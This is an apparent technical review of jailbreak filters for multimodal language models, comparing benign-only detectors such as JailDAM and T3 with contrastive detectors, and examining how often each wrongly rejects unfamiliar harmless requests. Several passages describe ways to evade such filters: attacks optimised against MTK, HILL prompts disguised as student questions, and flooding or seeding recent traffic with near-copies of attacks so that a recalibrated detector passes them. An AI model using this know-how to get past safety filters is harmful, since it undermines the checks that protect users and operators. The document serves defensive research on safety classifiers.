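The most direct evidence that a one-class jailbreak filter misclassifies unfamiliar harmless inputs as attacks comes from Hua and colleagues' tests of JailDAM. JailDAM's autoencoder learns to reconstruct how safe inputs relate to a list of harmful concepts. In the first test, the benign inputs came from MM-Vet, as did the training data, and the attacks came from MM-SafetyBench.

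For the second test, they kept the trained model and added two kinds of harmless input it had not been trained on: questions about medical images from VQA-RAD, and text-only instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks for language models.

| Measure | Familiar benign inputs only | Unfamiliar benign inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Recall | 0.976 | 0.945 |

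The fall in precision is the most dramatic result, but it is weak evidence because adding benign inputs lowers precision even if the false positive rate stays the same. Testing on about 14 times as many benign inputs would alone cause roughly the same fall.

Recall also fell slightly between the tests, from 0.976 to 0.945, even though the trained model was the same. Adding benign inputs can't change recall, which depends only on the attacks and the threshold when the model is fixed. Either the threshold or the set of attacks must therefore have changed, and Hua and colleagues don't explain which. If the threshold changed, the two precision figures come from filters with different settings.

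AUROC avoids both problems, and it also lets us infer how well the detector separates the added inputs from attacks. The AUROC on the second test is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the familiar and the added inputs. If the attacks were the same in both tests, the familiar inputs have an AUROC of 0.913. The average is 0.706, so the AUROC for the added inputs must be below 0.706.

The mean reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar questions, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. In Hua and colleagues' plots, the errors for the medical questions and the attacks overlap almost completely, so no threshold could accept most of the medical questions and reject most of the attacks. As in the two-axis example, the harmless group has a slightly higher mean error than the attacks.

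The text-only instructions, by contrast, had low errors, even though having no image seems a larger departure from MM-Vet than a change of subject. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the instructions' simplicity. A new kind of input can therefore still lie close to the training data by the detector's measure. A one-class detector risks rejecting only the unfamiliar harmless inputs that its representation places far from that data, and developers may find it hard to guess which ones those are.

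In this experiment, Hua and colleagues tested only one filter, JailDAM, on one collection of medical questions. JailDAM's autoencoder works on similarities to harmful concepts, so medical images might score high partly because they resemble concepts related to physical injury, and not only because they are unfamiliar. Testing other unfamiliar subjects, such as star charts or sheet music, would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also left out the simpler one-class detectors that had beaten JailDAM on the original test. Those detectors use different representations, and might place the medical images closer to the benign data or further away.

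Whether a one-class detector rejects unfamiliar harmless inputs depends heavily on the representation, as one apparent counterexample shows. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector fitted to safe text alone had false positive rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models. The paper's 18 benchmarks include tests of over-refusal. A single version trained only on safe English text also worked in more than 14 languages without retraining.

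Such a detector compares prompts by meaning, so an unfamiliar language such as Korean adds little distance if the detector's representation places a harmless Korean question near its English translation. A new subject is a harder case, because a representation of meaning has to place a question about chest scans away from a question about kitchens. The factor of 40 is the best case, and it compares the detector with other filters. It doesn't measure what share of harmless requests the detector rejects when their subject is missing from its training data.

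## Can a detector trained only on benign data be repaired?

Developers can try to repair a benign-only detector by adding more kinds of benign data, choosing a representation in which harm stands out, measuring something other than distance, or adjusting the detector to recent traffic. Each repair helps in some cases, but the published tests mostly use benign inputs of the same kinds as the training data, so they provide little evidence of how well the repairs work on unfamiliar benign inputs.

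### Broader benign data

The obvious repair is to train the detector on chest scan questions too. In the two-number example, where each request has a value for intent and a value for topic, the detector was trained only on questions centred at (0, 0) and rejected 98% of the scan questions centred at (0, 5). Suppose the developer adds scan questions to the training data and scores each input by its distance from the nearer of the two groups. With the threshold still at 3, the detector rejects only about 1% of scan questions and still catches 87% of the attacks at (4, 0). The repair barely affects attack detection because the new group is far from the attacks.

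Other harmless groups are closer to the attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe pseudo-malicious prompts, which are harmless but contain words associated with harm, such as a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. If these prompts centre on (2.5, 0), adding them as a third benign group cuts the share of attacks caught from 87% to about 10%, because most attacks then lie within 3 units of something benign.

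Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice when they added pseudo-malicious prompts, labelled benign, to the training data of seven existing jailbreak detectors. False positives on such prompts fell for all seven, but six of the detectors caught fewer attacks. SaP's FPR on such prompts fell from 3% to 1%, and its TPR fell from 73% to 41%. The exception was SelfDefend, which uses a language model to judge each request. Its FPR fell from 55% to 26%, and it still caught 99% of attacks. Several of the seven learn from harmful examples, so this is only indirect evidence about one-class detectors.

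A broad benign set can make attacks look more normal than harmless inputs. Ganguly and colleagues fitted several standard detectors to safe prompts from large, general collections of instructions. On AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, so it usually scored the attacks as more normal than the safe prompts. One likely reason is that AdvBench requests are phrased like short, ordinary instructions, so they fall near the middle of the training data, which also includes long and unusual safe prompts.

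In the extreme case, the benign set itself contains harmful examples. Ganguly and colleagues took pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and treated the response people preferred as safe and the other as harmful. Many of the "safe" responses contained toxic text, such as lists of profanities. No detector they tried did much better than chance.

Benign training data also stays incomplete, because people keep finding new uses for a chatbot and their requests vary widely. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) addresses the same problem in detecting text written by language models. It treats machine-written text as the normal class, because that text forms a compact cluster, and human writing as the outliers, because it spans too many styles and domains for the training data to represent fully. A jailbreak filter that models benign requests does the opposite, treating the varied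 class as normal.

### Better representations

A better representation could help with kinds of input the developer never thought to collect. If it moved the scan questions from (0, 5) to (0, 1), the original detector would reject about 4% of them instead of 98%, without being trained on any.

With the Mahalanobis distance, this requires scan questions to differ only slightly from familiar questions, compared with how much the familiar questions differ among themselves. Shrinking the whole topic axis isn't enough, because it reduces both differences by the same factor. The distance is measured relative to the spread of the benign data, so this leaves it unchanged.

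Hua and colleagues report the best results for this repair. Their Mahalanobis detector, trained only on benign data, used hidden states from layer 16 of LLaVA. Its average AUROC was 99.4%, compared with 95.5% for JailDAM, and it scored above 99% on each of the three attack collections. Access to the model's internals doesn't explain the result by itself, because HiddenDetect and GradSafe also use LLaVA's internals and reached only 80.5% and 85.1%.

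But the benign test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so these results don't show how the detector would score medical scans or any other unfamiliar harmless input. Hua and colleagues warn that a test with one benign dataset may not capture the complexity of real use.

### Following an input through the layers

Zhang and colleagues change what the detector measures. Their method, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), records which known prompts a new prompt resembles at each layer of the model. They argue that a jailbreak tends to resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others, because it wraps a harmful request in text designed to get the model to comply. An ordinary harmless prompt should resemble other harmless prompts in every layer.

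The method needs a reference bank, which contains 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts but no jailbreaks. For each new prompt, it works as follows:

1. At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
2. It finds the ten nearest benign ones and averages their positions in the sorted list. If the ten nearest references are all benign, the average is 5.5. If 40 malicious references are closer than any benign one, the average is at least 45.5.
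3. The averages from all the layers form a list, the prompt's trajectory. An isolation forest fitted to benign trajectories gives the list an anomaly score.

Positions in a sorted list don't depend on how far away the references are. A scan question could be far from every reference prompt and still get a low average if the nearest ones are benign. MTK thus avoids the main reason a distance score rejects unfamiliar inputs, although an unfamiliar prompt's nearest references may not be benign.

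MTK's isolation forest learns from benign trajectories alone, but those trajectories carry information only because the bank also contains harmful requests. If the bank contained only benign prompts, the ten nearest would always rank 1 to 10, so every input would have an average rank of 5.5 at every layer. MTK is therefore weak evidence of what benign data can do by itself.

On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 95% of the attacks in one test while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of pseudo-malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to produce the 5% rate, so the 2% is more informative. When they optimised attacks specifically to evade MTK, it still caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, another open model. Four other detectors caught between 0% and 28% of attacks tailored to them.

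Both false positive rates were measured on familiar kinds of input. The ordinary prompts came from a collection called Dolly and the pseudo-malicious ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, and the benign half of the reference bank contains 300 prompts from Dolly and 200 from OR-Bench. The same applies to the version for images, because MTK's bank included 50 questions from the collection that supplied the test. That version had FPRs of 1.4% and 7.3% on pseudo-malicious image questions, depending on the model, while JailDAM had 27.1% and 21.4%.

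Zhang and colleagues did use some benign test sets that were not in the bank. In the main image test, the bank's benign questions came mostly from VQA, a large collection of questions about images, while the benign test questions came from MM-Vet. MTK's average AUROC was 0.940 with LLaVA and 0.924 with Qwen-VL. This is better evidence than a test on the training dataset, but both collections consist of general questions about images, so MM-Vet is more a new dataset than a new kind of input. AUROC also doesn't measure how many MM-Vet questions a threshold set on VQA would reject.

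### Does Trust The Typical show that benign data is enough?

T3, a detector from Ganguly and colleagues, is the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that benign-only detectors reject too many harmless inputs. Whether it is a real counterexample depends on how it works and on the basis for the claim that it produces up to 40 times fewer false positives.

T3 encodes each prompt with three text encoders and takes four measurements per encoder. The measurements use neighbourhoods, which are balls that reach from a prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour. Precision records whether the new prompt falls inside any safe reference prompt's neighbourhood, and density records how many of these neighbourhoods contain it. Recall and coverage use a neighbourhood around the new prompt, sized by its neighbours in the batch of prompts under test. Recall records how many safe reference prompts fall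 inside it, and coverage records whether any do. A one-class model fitted to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts then gives the anomaly score.

The training data for most tests were about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are general collections of instructions or conversations. An appendix adds a fourth source, hh-rlhf, the dataset whose "safe" responses contain toxic text. The table gives results for the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine.

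| Test | Harmful inputs | AUROC | Published "FPR@95" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social media posts | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| PolyGuard Code | Policy violations involving code | 0.995 | 1.0% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreak benchmark | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts, against safe prompts that often trigger refusals | 0.934 | 25.2% |

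The paper defines FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts that a filter rejects when its threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. The published numbers don't fit this definition. The OR-Bench test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and T3's rate to two decimal places is 25.17%. That is 151 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives the same percentage. Similarly, every rate in the HarmBench results is a multiple of 0.5%, which is expected if the rates are shares of 200 attacks but would be unlikely if they were shares of the 15,000 safe test prompts.

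The F1 scores also support this interpretation. Five of the weakest detectors on OR-Bench have an F1 of 0.8333, which is exactly what a filter would get by passing everything if "safe" were the positive class. The column therefore appears to give the share of harmful prompts that get through when the filter accepts 95% of safe ones. On that reading, T3 missed 2% of the offensive posts and 58.5% of the HarmBench requests at a fixed FPR of 5%. The factor of 40 would then describe missed harmful inputs, not false alarms. The AUROC figures are unaffected because AUROC doesn't depend on which class is positive.

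Even with the published definition, the tests contain little unfamiliar harmless input. For OR-Bench, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 safe prompts from the same pool as the 1,500 test prompts. In most other tests, only the harmful prompts came from the new benchmark, while the safe ones were held out from the general safe collections. A detector that rejected every prompt about code would therefore do very well on the code test. The results in more than 14 languages have the same weakness, because the benchmarks supplied harmful prompts without matching harmless ones in each language.

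In one comparison, Ganguly and colleagues used mathematical problems as the normal data and harmless questions about philosophy, literature and cooking as the unfamiliar inputs. Nearly all the detectors separated the two, often almost perfectly. They count this as a success because an operator may want to keep a mathematics assistant on its subject, but the same behavior would be over-rejection in a filter meant to stop attacks.

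HILL is a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 separated 46 HILL prompts from ordinary Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. But the test didn't include real students' questions in the same style, so T3 may have detected the style instead of the harmful intent.

T3's results also depend on the other prompts in the batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the published error rate rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. An attack in a batch of similar attacks has a small neighbourhood, which is unlikely to contain a safe reference prompt. The same attack in a batch of ordinary requests would have a larger neighbourhood and could look safer. A sudden run of similar scan questions could look like an attack. These effects follow from the definitions, but their size in real traffic is unknown.

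### Recalibrating on recent traffic

An operator can also update the detector as users' inputs change. The simplest way is to reset the threshold regularly using recent inputs. In the two-number example, the overall FPR was about 6% once scan questions made up 5% of benign traffic. Raising the threshold from 3 to about 5.9 brings the overall FPR back to 1.1%. However, the detector still rejects about 22% of scan questions, and it now catches only 4% of the attacks at (4, 0) instead of 87%.

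Refitting the detector works better, because the benign data then includes recent scan questions. But the old detector still screens the first requests of any new kind, and if that kind is rare, there may be too few examples to change the fit.

The greater risk is that recent traffic contains attacks. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that it would have rejected a share α of recent inputs. Suppose also that attacks make up a share c of all recent inputs and score higher than every benign input. If c is larger than α, the new threshold catches only a fraction α / c of similar attacks. With α at 1% and one attack per thousand inputs, the threshold still catches every attack and rejects about 0.9% of benign inputs. But if an attacker floods the service until attacks make up 10% of traffic, the new threshold catches only a tenth of them.

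Refitting the detector on refreshed benign data can be easier to exploit. If a nearest-neighbour detector uses k = 3, as Hua and colleagues' did, three near-copies of an attack in that data are enough to bring the attack's score close to zero, so the next copy would pass.

Before refitting, the operator could discard every input the current detector flags. This would keep out the attacks the detector already recognises, but also the unfamiliar harmless requests the refit was supposed to add. Something outside the detector, such as a person reading the flagged inputs, would have to separate the two. That person would also produce labelled attacks, which a benign-only detector cannot use.

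## What changes when a detector also learns from malicious examples?

A contrastive detector can use those labelled attacks. It compares each input with both the benign examples and the attacks, so an input that is far from every benign example can still pass if it is even further from the attacks.

### The likelihood ratio

The quantity behind this comparison is the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = p(x | malicious) / p(x | benign)

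A ratio of 30 means the input is 30 times as probable among malicious inputs as among benign ones. It may still be harmless, because attacks are rare.

Suppose a chatbot receives only four kinds of request, in these invented proportions:

| Kind of request | Share of benign inputs | Share of malicious inputs | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an everyday photograph | 98.1% | 19.9% | 0.2 |
| Request to play a role | 1.0% | 30.0% | 30 |
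| Instruction drawn inside an image | 0.5% | 50.0% | 100 |
| Question about a chest scan | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.25 |

The operator will accept an FPR of up to 1.5%. A benign-only detector first rejects the types of input that are rarest among benign inputs, here the scan questions and the drawn instructions. Rejecting both gives an FPR of 0.9% and catches 50.1% of the attacks. Rejecting the role-play requests too would raise the FPR to 1.9%, which is over the limit. A detector that ranks inputs by Λ first rejects the drawn instructions and the role-play requests. It accepts the scan questions and catches 80% of the attacks at an FPR of exactly 1.5%.

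Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no rule can do better than this ranking. Let R be the rule that flags x when Λ(x) > η, with η chosen so that R has an FPR of α. Then for any other rule R′:

if FPR(R′) ≤ α, then TPR(R′) ≤ TPR(R)

To see why, suppose R′ has the same FPR as R but flags different inputs. It must then pass some inputs with a ratio above η and flag some with a ratio of η or less, and these two sets contain the same share b of benign inputs. Flagging the first set instead of the second keeps the FPR the same, but catches more than η × b of the attacks and misses at most η × b that R′ caught, so R′ was not the best rule.

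Hua and colleagues base their case for contrastive detection on this lemma. They test the hypothesis that an input is benign and describe their scores as approximations to log Λ.

The lemma assumes that the developer knows both distributions and that neither changes. In practice, developers have only samples, and attackers can change their methods once they learn what a filter catches. If the developer's estimate of p(x | benign) leaves out scan questions, the lemma gives the best rule for traffic without them, and that rule may reject harmless scan questions when they arrive.

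### What a benign-only detector assumes about attacks

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) show in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that a detector trained only on benign examples still makes an implicit assumption about attacks. This assumption enters through the reference distribution against which density is measured. Common methods such as Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates take that distribution to be uniform.

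The likelihood ratio makes the consequence easy to see. If attacks are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, p(x | malicious) has the same value u everywhere, and

Λ(x) > η exactly when p(x | benign) < u / η

The right-hand side is the one-class rule with a cut-off of τ = u / η, so rejecting low-density inputs is the best possible rule if attacks are equally likely to appear anywhere.

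Steinwart and colleagues prove more generally that finding the low-density region is the same problem as classifying normal data against samples from the reference distribution. A density cut-off of 0.25, for example, is equivalent to mixing 80% normal data with 20% reference data and assigning each input to its more probable source. This justifies the older heuristic of generating artificial anomalies and training an ordinary classifier to separate them from real data, which works if the anomalies come from a suitable distribution and are mixed in the right proportion.

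An even spread describes jailbreaks poorly. Attackers want harmful answers, so their requests should concentrate where a request is both harmful and likely to succeed. Whether attacks are evenly spread also depends on the representation. Attacks spread evenly in CLIP's representation would generally be uneven in LLaVA's, because the two models stretch and compress different regions. Li and colleagues point out that such a transformation of the input changes a probability density but not a ratio of two densities.

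The assumption matters a lot in the two-number example, where familiar benign questions centre on (0, 0), with intent as the first number and topic as the second. If attacks are spread evenly over a square running from −10 to 10 on both axes, the ratio is about 47 for the attack at (4, 0) and about 4,200 for the harmless scan question at (0, 5). The detector is then right to score the scan question as more suspicious.

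### Adding the attacks to the two-number example

Now suppose the developer has collected attacks and found that they centre on (4, 0), with the same spread as the benign questions. A simple contrastive score is

score = distance to the benign centre − distance to the malicious centre

A positive score means that the input is closer to the attacks.

| Input | Position | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Score |
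|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a familiar topic | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless scan question | (0, 5) | 5 | 6.4 | −1.4 |
| Harmless scan question that sounds like an attack | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 5 | 1.4 |

With a threshold of 0, the filter rejects the attack and passes the ordinary scan question. The last row could represent a customs doctor's question about which swallowed drug packets an X-ray might miss. The filter rejects this question because the representation gives it the same intent value as an attack. A contrastive detector can give unfamiliarity less weight, but it can't correct a representation that encodes a harmless purpose as harmful.

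The likelihood ratio itself gives a similar result. When both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the topic terms in the two densities cancel:

Λ = e^(4 × intent − 8)

The best rule therefore uses only intent. With a threshold of about 2.29, it rejects 1.1% of familiar questions, the same as the benign-only detector. But it catches 96% of the attacks instead of 87%, and rejects 1.1% of the scan questions instead of 98%.

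The difference between distances only approximates this rule. The inputs at (4, 0) and (4, 5) have the same likelihood ratio, about 3,000, but scores of 4 and 1.4. Hua and colleagues describe a score of this form as monotonically related to the log-likelihood ratio, meaning that the two always rank inputs in the same order. In this example, that would be true if the distances were squared, but it isn't true of the unsquared distances. The squared and unsquared versions make the same decisions at a threshold of 0 but can disagree at other thresholds.

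Whether the filter accepts the scan question also depends on where the malicious examples lie. If the collected attacks centred on (4, 5), perhaps because many of them used medical images, the scan question would be 5 from the benign centre and 4 from the malicious one. Its score would be 1, and the filter would reject it because the detector had learned to treat medical images as a sign of attack.

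The spread of the attacks also affects what the filter rejects. Suppose the attacks again centre on (4, 0) but vary twice as much as the benign questions in every direction. Measured relative to each group's spread, the scan question is now 3.2 from the malicious group and still 5 from the benign one. Its score is 1.8, its likelihood ratio is about 400, and the filter rejects it. Widely scattered attacks bring the detector closer to the even-spread assumption, under which anything unfamiliar looks malicious. Developers who fit a single broad cluster to many different kinds of attack could therefore bring back the over-rejection they were trying to remove.

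### Outlier exposure

Researchers were training anomaly detectors on examples of anomalies before jailbreak filters existed. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained detectors on normal data and a large, varied set of outliers. These outliers came from different datasets than the test anomalies, so the detectors had to generalise from the outliers they had seen to anomalies they had not.

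Most of their experiments started from a classifier, such as a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. A common anomaly score for such a network is based on its highest class probability, on the theory that it will be less confident about an image from none of its categories. Networks are often confident anyway. Outlier exposure adds a term to the training objective to discourage this:

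loss = classification loss on normal data + λ × H(uniform; f(x′))

Here x′ is an outlier and f(x′) is the network's list of class probabilities for it. H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability (10% each for ten classes). The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

| Normal data | FPR without exposure | FPR with exposure | AUROC without | AUROC with |
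|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 categories) | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 categories) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.616 | 0.893 |

Each FPR is for a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies for images, or 90% for text. Detection depended on the kind of outlier used in training. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. But a classifier of house numbers trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could detect emojis and letters from street signs as anomalies.

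A few real outliers can be enough to train an effective detector, at least for images. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) treated one ImageNet category at a time as normal and 29 others as anomalous. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the normal category from 64 random images, none of them from the test categories, did better than the best previous method, which had an AUROC of 0.857. With the full set of outliers, the classifier reached 0.977.

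Ruff and colleagues suggest that each photograph contains informative detail at several scales. Their finding that blurring the outliers even slightly made detection much worse supports this. Hidden states and prompts are structured differently from photographs, so a jailbreak filter may need more examples. Ruff and colleagues also say they don't claim that ordinary classification solves anomaly detection in general.

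In all these experiments, the detector was supposed to flag anything unfamiliar, harmless or not. Hua and colleagues cite outlier exposure as inspiration for their jailbreak detectors, but they use malicious inputs as the outliers and include varied benign inputs in the normal data. Using malicious outliers instead of random ones changes the detector's target from unfamiliar inputs to malicious ones.

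### Training with attacks and scoring against them

A detector can use malicious examples to learn its representation, to score new inputs, or both. A contrastive loss is a training objective that moves benign and malicious examples apart in the representation. After training, a contrastive score compares how well a new input fits each group.

Deep SAD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, introduced, uses anomalies only during training. It extends Deep SVDD, the one-class method that trains a network φ to place normal examples close to a fixed centre c. Deep SAD adds labelled examples to the objective. Leaving out a standard penalty on large network weights, it minimises

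(1 / (n + m)) × [ Σᵢ dᵢ² + η Σⱼ (dⱼ²)^yⱼ ]

where d is an example's distance from c after the network has transformed it. The first sum covers n unlabelled examples, most of which should be normal. The second covers m labelled ones, with y = 1 for normal examples and y = −1 for anomalies. The weight η here is unrelated to the threshold on the likelihood ratio.

The exponent gives the two labels opposite effects. A normal example adds its squared distance from the centre to the loss, so training pulls it towards the centre. An anomaly adds the inverse of its squared distance, which is 4 at a distance of 0.5 but only 0.25 at a distance of 2, so training pushes it away. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance for anomalies, but the loss then had no lower limit and training diverged.

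Deep SAD doesn't try to gather anomalies into a cluster, because anomalies needn't resemble one another. The Deep SAD paper argues that an ordinary classifier learns to recognise only anomalies like those in its training data. A compact normal region offers some protection against other kinds. But the score is still the distance from c, so a jailbreak filter using Deep SAD will reject scan questions if the trained network places them far from c, even if they are also far from the attacks.

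Later tests also suggest that Deep SAD works less well when anomalies are varied. In one comparison, *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* drew its labelled anomalies from one category at a time. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) revisited that comparison but allowed anomalies from several categories, and Deep SAD performed worse than in the original results. A collection of jailbreaks is also likely to contain several kinds of attack.

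| | Score uses distance to benign examples only | Score compares benign and malicious examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Representation not trained on attacks** | Mahalanobis distance on hidden states | Difference of Mahalanobis distances on hidden states |
| **Representation trained on attacks** | Deep SAD | MCD and KCD, the detectors from Hua and colleagues |

A contrastive loss could reduce over-rejection even with a benign-only score. In the two-number example, the benign questions and the attacks at (4, 0) have the same range of topics, so keeping the topic doesn't help a network separate them. If the network shrank topic to a tenth of its size and left intent unchanged, the scan question would move from (0, 5) to (0, 0.5). Its ordinary distance from the benign centre would then be 0.5, compared with 4 for the attack. But the training data contain almost nothing near (0, 5), so the loss doesn't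 force the network to shrink topic there.

### Does the case against outlier exposure apply to malice?

Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure doesn't fix the problems with out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. A network trained with outlier exposure still has only the original categories to choose from. Its score still measures uncertainty about which category applies, which can be high even for a familiar image.

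They also tested the method on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Exposure to outliers improved detection of most new categories but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories in altered or differently sourced images. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs.

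Giving the network an extra category for outliers removes the first objection, but Li and colleagues found that this works only when the training outliers resemble those the network meets in use. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like keyboards and porcupines.

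The objection that a detector answers the wrong question is much weaker for a filter that targets malice, because the operator wants to know whether an input is benign or malicious. Malicious inputs are also all meant to obtain harmful output, while inputs grouped only as "anything else" share no such purpose. A representation may not capture that purpose, however.

A novelty detector should flag a hamster, so the hamster result, in which it passes one because it resembles a porcupine, is a mistake. But a jailbreak filter should pass an unfamiliar harmless input that resembles familiar harmless ones, so the same behaviour would be correct. It would be a mistake only if the input were an attack, and Li and colleagues' warning about unrepresentative outliers applies fully to that case.

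The loss of accuracy applies less directly to a separate filter that reads a chatbot's hidden states. That loss came from retraining the classifier itself, whereas the filter doesn't change the chatbot's answers to the inputs it lets through. But the filter is also a classifier, and if training on attacks teaches it to treat a medical image or an unusual format as a sign of malice, it will wrongly reject more harmless questions of that kind.

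## How do contrastive jailbreak detectors compute their scores?

Developers don't know the two distributions in the likelihood ratio, so they have to approximate the ratio from labelled examples. Hua and colleagues do this in a framework called Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which uses the hidden states of the model it protects. RCS has two versions, Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) and K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), which differ only in how they compute the final score.

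To set up RCS, developers choose one layer of the model and train a small network, the projection, to compress that layer's hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 256. They then store the compressed benign and malicious examples, or a statistical summary of them. When a request arrives, the detector compresses the last token's hidden state at that layer, scores it against the stored data and compares the score with a threshold.

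### Choosing a layer

Some layers separate harmful from harmless requests better than others. Hua and colleagues compare layers on SGXSTest, a set of 100 prompt pairs with nearly the same wording but different intent, like the two questions about Shopee. The prompts in a pair share a topic and style, so a gap between the harmful and harmless groups probably reflects intent.

Contrastive jailbreak detectors measure the gap in three ways. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, with two benign prompts at 0 and 1 and two malicious ones at 4 and 5.

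| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 / ‖w‖ | 3 |
| Silhouette | average of (b − a) / max(a, b) | 0.75 |
| Distance ratio | ‖μ_benign − μ_malicious‖ / average distance within a group | 4 |

The margin is the widest gap a flat boundary can leave between the groups, and w is the vector that defines the boundary. In the silhouette, a is a prompt's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the other group. The distance ratio is the distance between the group centres divided by the typical distance between members of the same group.

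Hua and colleagues put the three measures on a common scale from 0 to 1 and average them. In LLaVA, which has 32 layers, layers 16, 15 and 14 scored highest, at 0.799, 0.789 and 0.780. Across layers, the scores correlated with actual detection performance at above 0.8. The analysis takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor, so developers don't need to train a detector for every layer.

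The margin is the least reliable of the three measures. With only 200 prompts and 4,096 numbers per prompt, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even random ones, so only the width of the gap is informative. Doubling all the hidden states doubles that width but doesn't change the silhouette or the distance ratio. Layers whose hidden states have larger values can therefore score better on the margin unless developers rescale them first.

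Carefully paired prompts are not essential for choosing a layer. When Hua and colleagues used unrelated prompts from Alpaca and AdvBench, the best layers were 20, 17 and 19. With RCS's training data, the best layers were 17, 18 and 16, and detection was slightly better at layer 17 than at layer 16. Choosing a layer near the middle seems to matter more than finding the exact best one.

### Training the projection

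The projection learns from 2,000 examples in six datasets.

| Class | Dataset | Input | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Alpaca | Text | 500 |
| Benign | OpenAssistant | Text | 282 |
| Benign | MM-Vet | Text and image | 218 |
| Malicious | AdvBench | Text | 300 |
| Malicious | DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts found in use | Text | 150 |
| Malicious | JailBreakV-28K | Text and image | 550 |

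Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms, αL_dataset + βL_sep. If zᵢ is the compressed version of example i, the terms are

L_dataset = Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over pairs from the same dataset + Σ max(0, m_d − ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖) over pairs from different datasets

L_sep = max(0, m_s − ‖μ_benign − μ_malicious‖)

The dataset term gathers each dataset into a cluster and keeps the clusters apart. Suppose the margin m_d is 1. Two Alpaca prompts at a distance of 0.3 add 0.3 to the loss, so training pulls them together. An Alpaca prompt and an AdvBench prompt at a distance of 0.4 add 0.6, so training pushes them apart until they are at least 1 apart. (The paper's text describes this penalty as applying to distances above the margin, but its formula applies it to distances below.)

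The separation term pushes the average benign example away from the average malicious one until they are m_s apart. Because it uses only averages, it can leave individual malicious examples among the benign ones. For example, if half the malicious examples lay at 0 with the benign ones and half at 10, the averages would be 5 apart, but the detector couldn't distinguish the first half from benign examples. The dataset term would push that half out of the benign clusters.

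The dataset term separates Alpaca from MM-Vet as strongly as it separates Alpaca from AdvBench, because it doesn't use the labels "benign" and "malicious". Any feature that identifies a dataset therefore helps reduce the loss, including its topic, its format and whether it has images. Hua and colleagues describe the projection as suppressing irrelevant variation, but training on this term leads the network to keep some of it.

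Images are a particular concern because 72% of training examples with an image are malicious, compared with 37% of those without one. The only benign training examples with images are the 218 from MM-Vet. If the projection places the question about the chest scan, which includes an image, far from these, the nearest examples with images may be attacks.

### Scoring with MCD

MCD treats each dataset as a separate cloud of points with its own mean and covariance matrix. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest benign dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

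s_MCD = min D(z; benign datasets) − min D(z; malicious datasets)

Suppose the scan question is at distances of 24, 22 and 19 from the three benign datasets and 25, 27 and 22 from the three malicious ones. Its score is the smallest benign distance minus the smallest malicious distance, or 19 − 22 = −3. An attack at a distance of 21 from the nearest benign dataset and 17 from the nearest malicious one scores 21 − 17 = 4. Distances this large are normal with 256 numbers. A typical member of a dataset is about 16 from that dataset's mean, because each number adds about 1 to the squared distance.

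Two of the datasets, MM-Vet and DAN, have fewer examples than the representation has numbers, so MCD regularises the covariance matrices with a method called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)Σ + λv̄I

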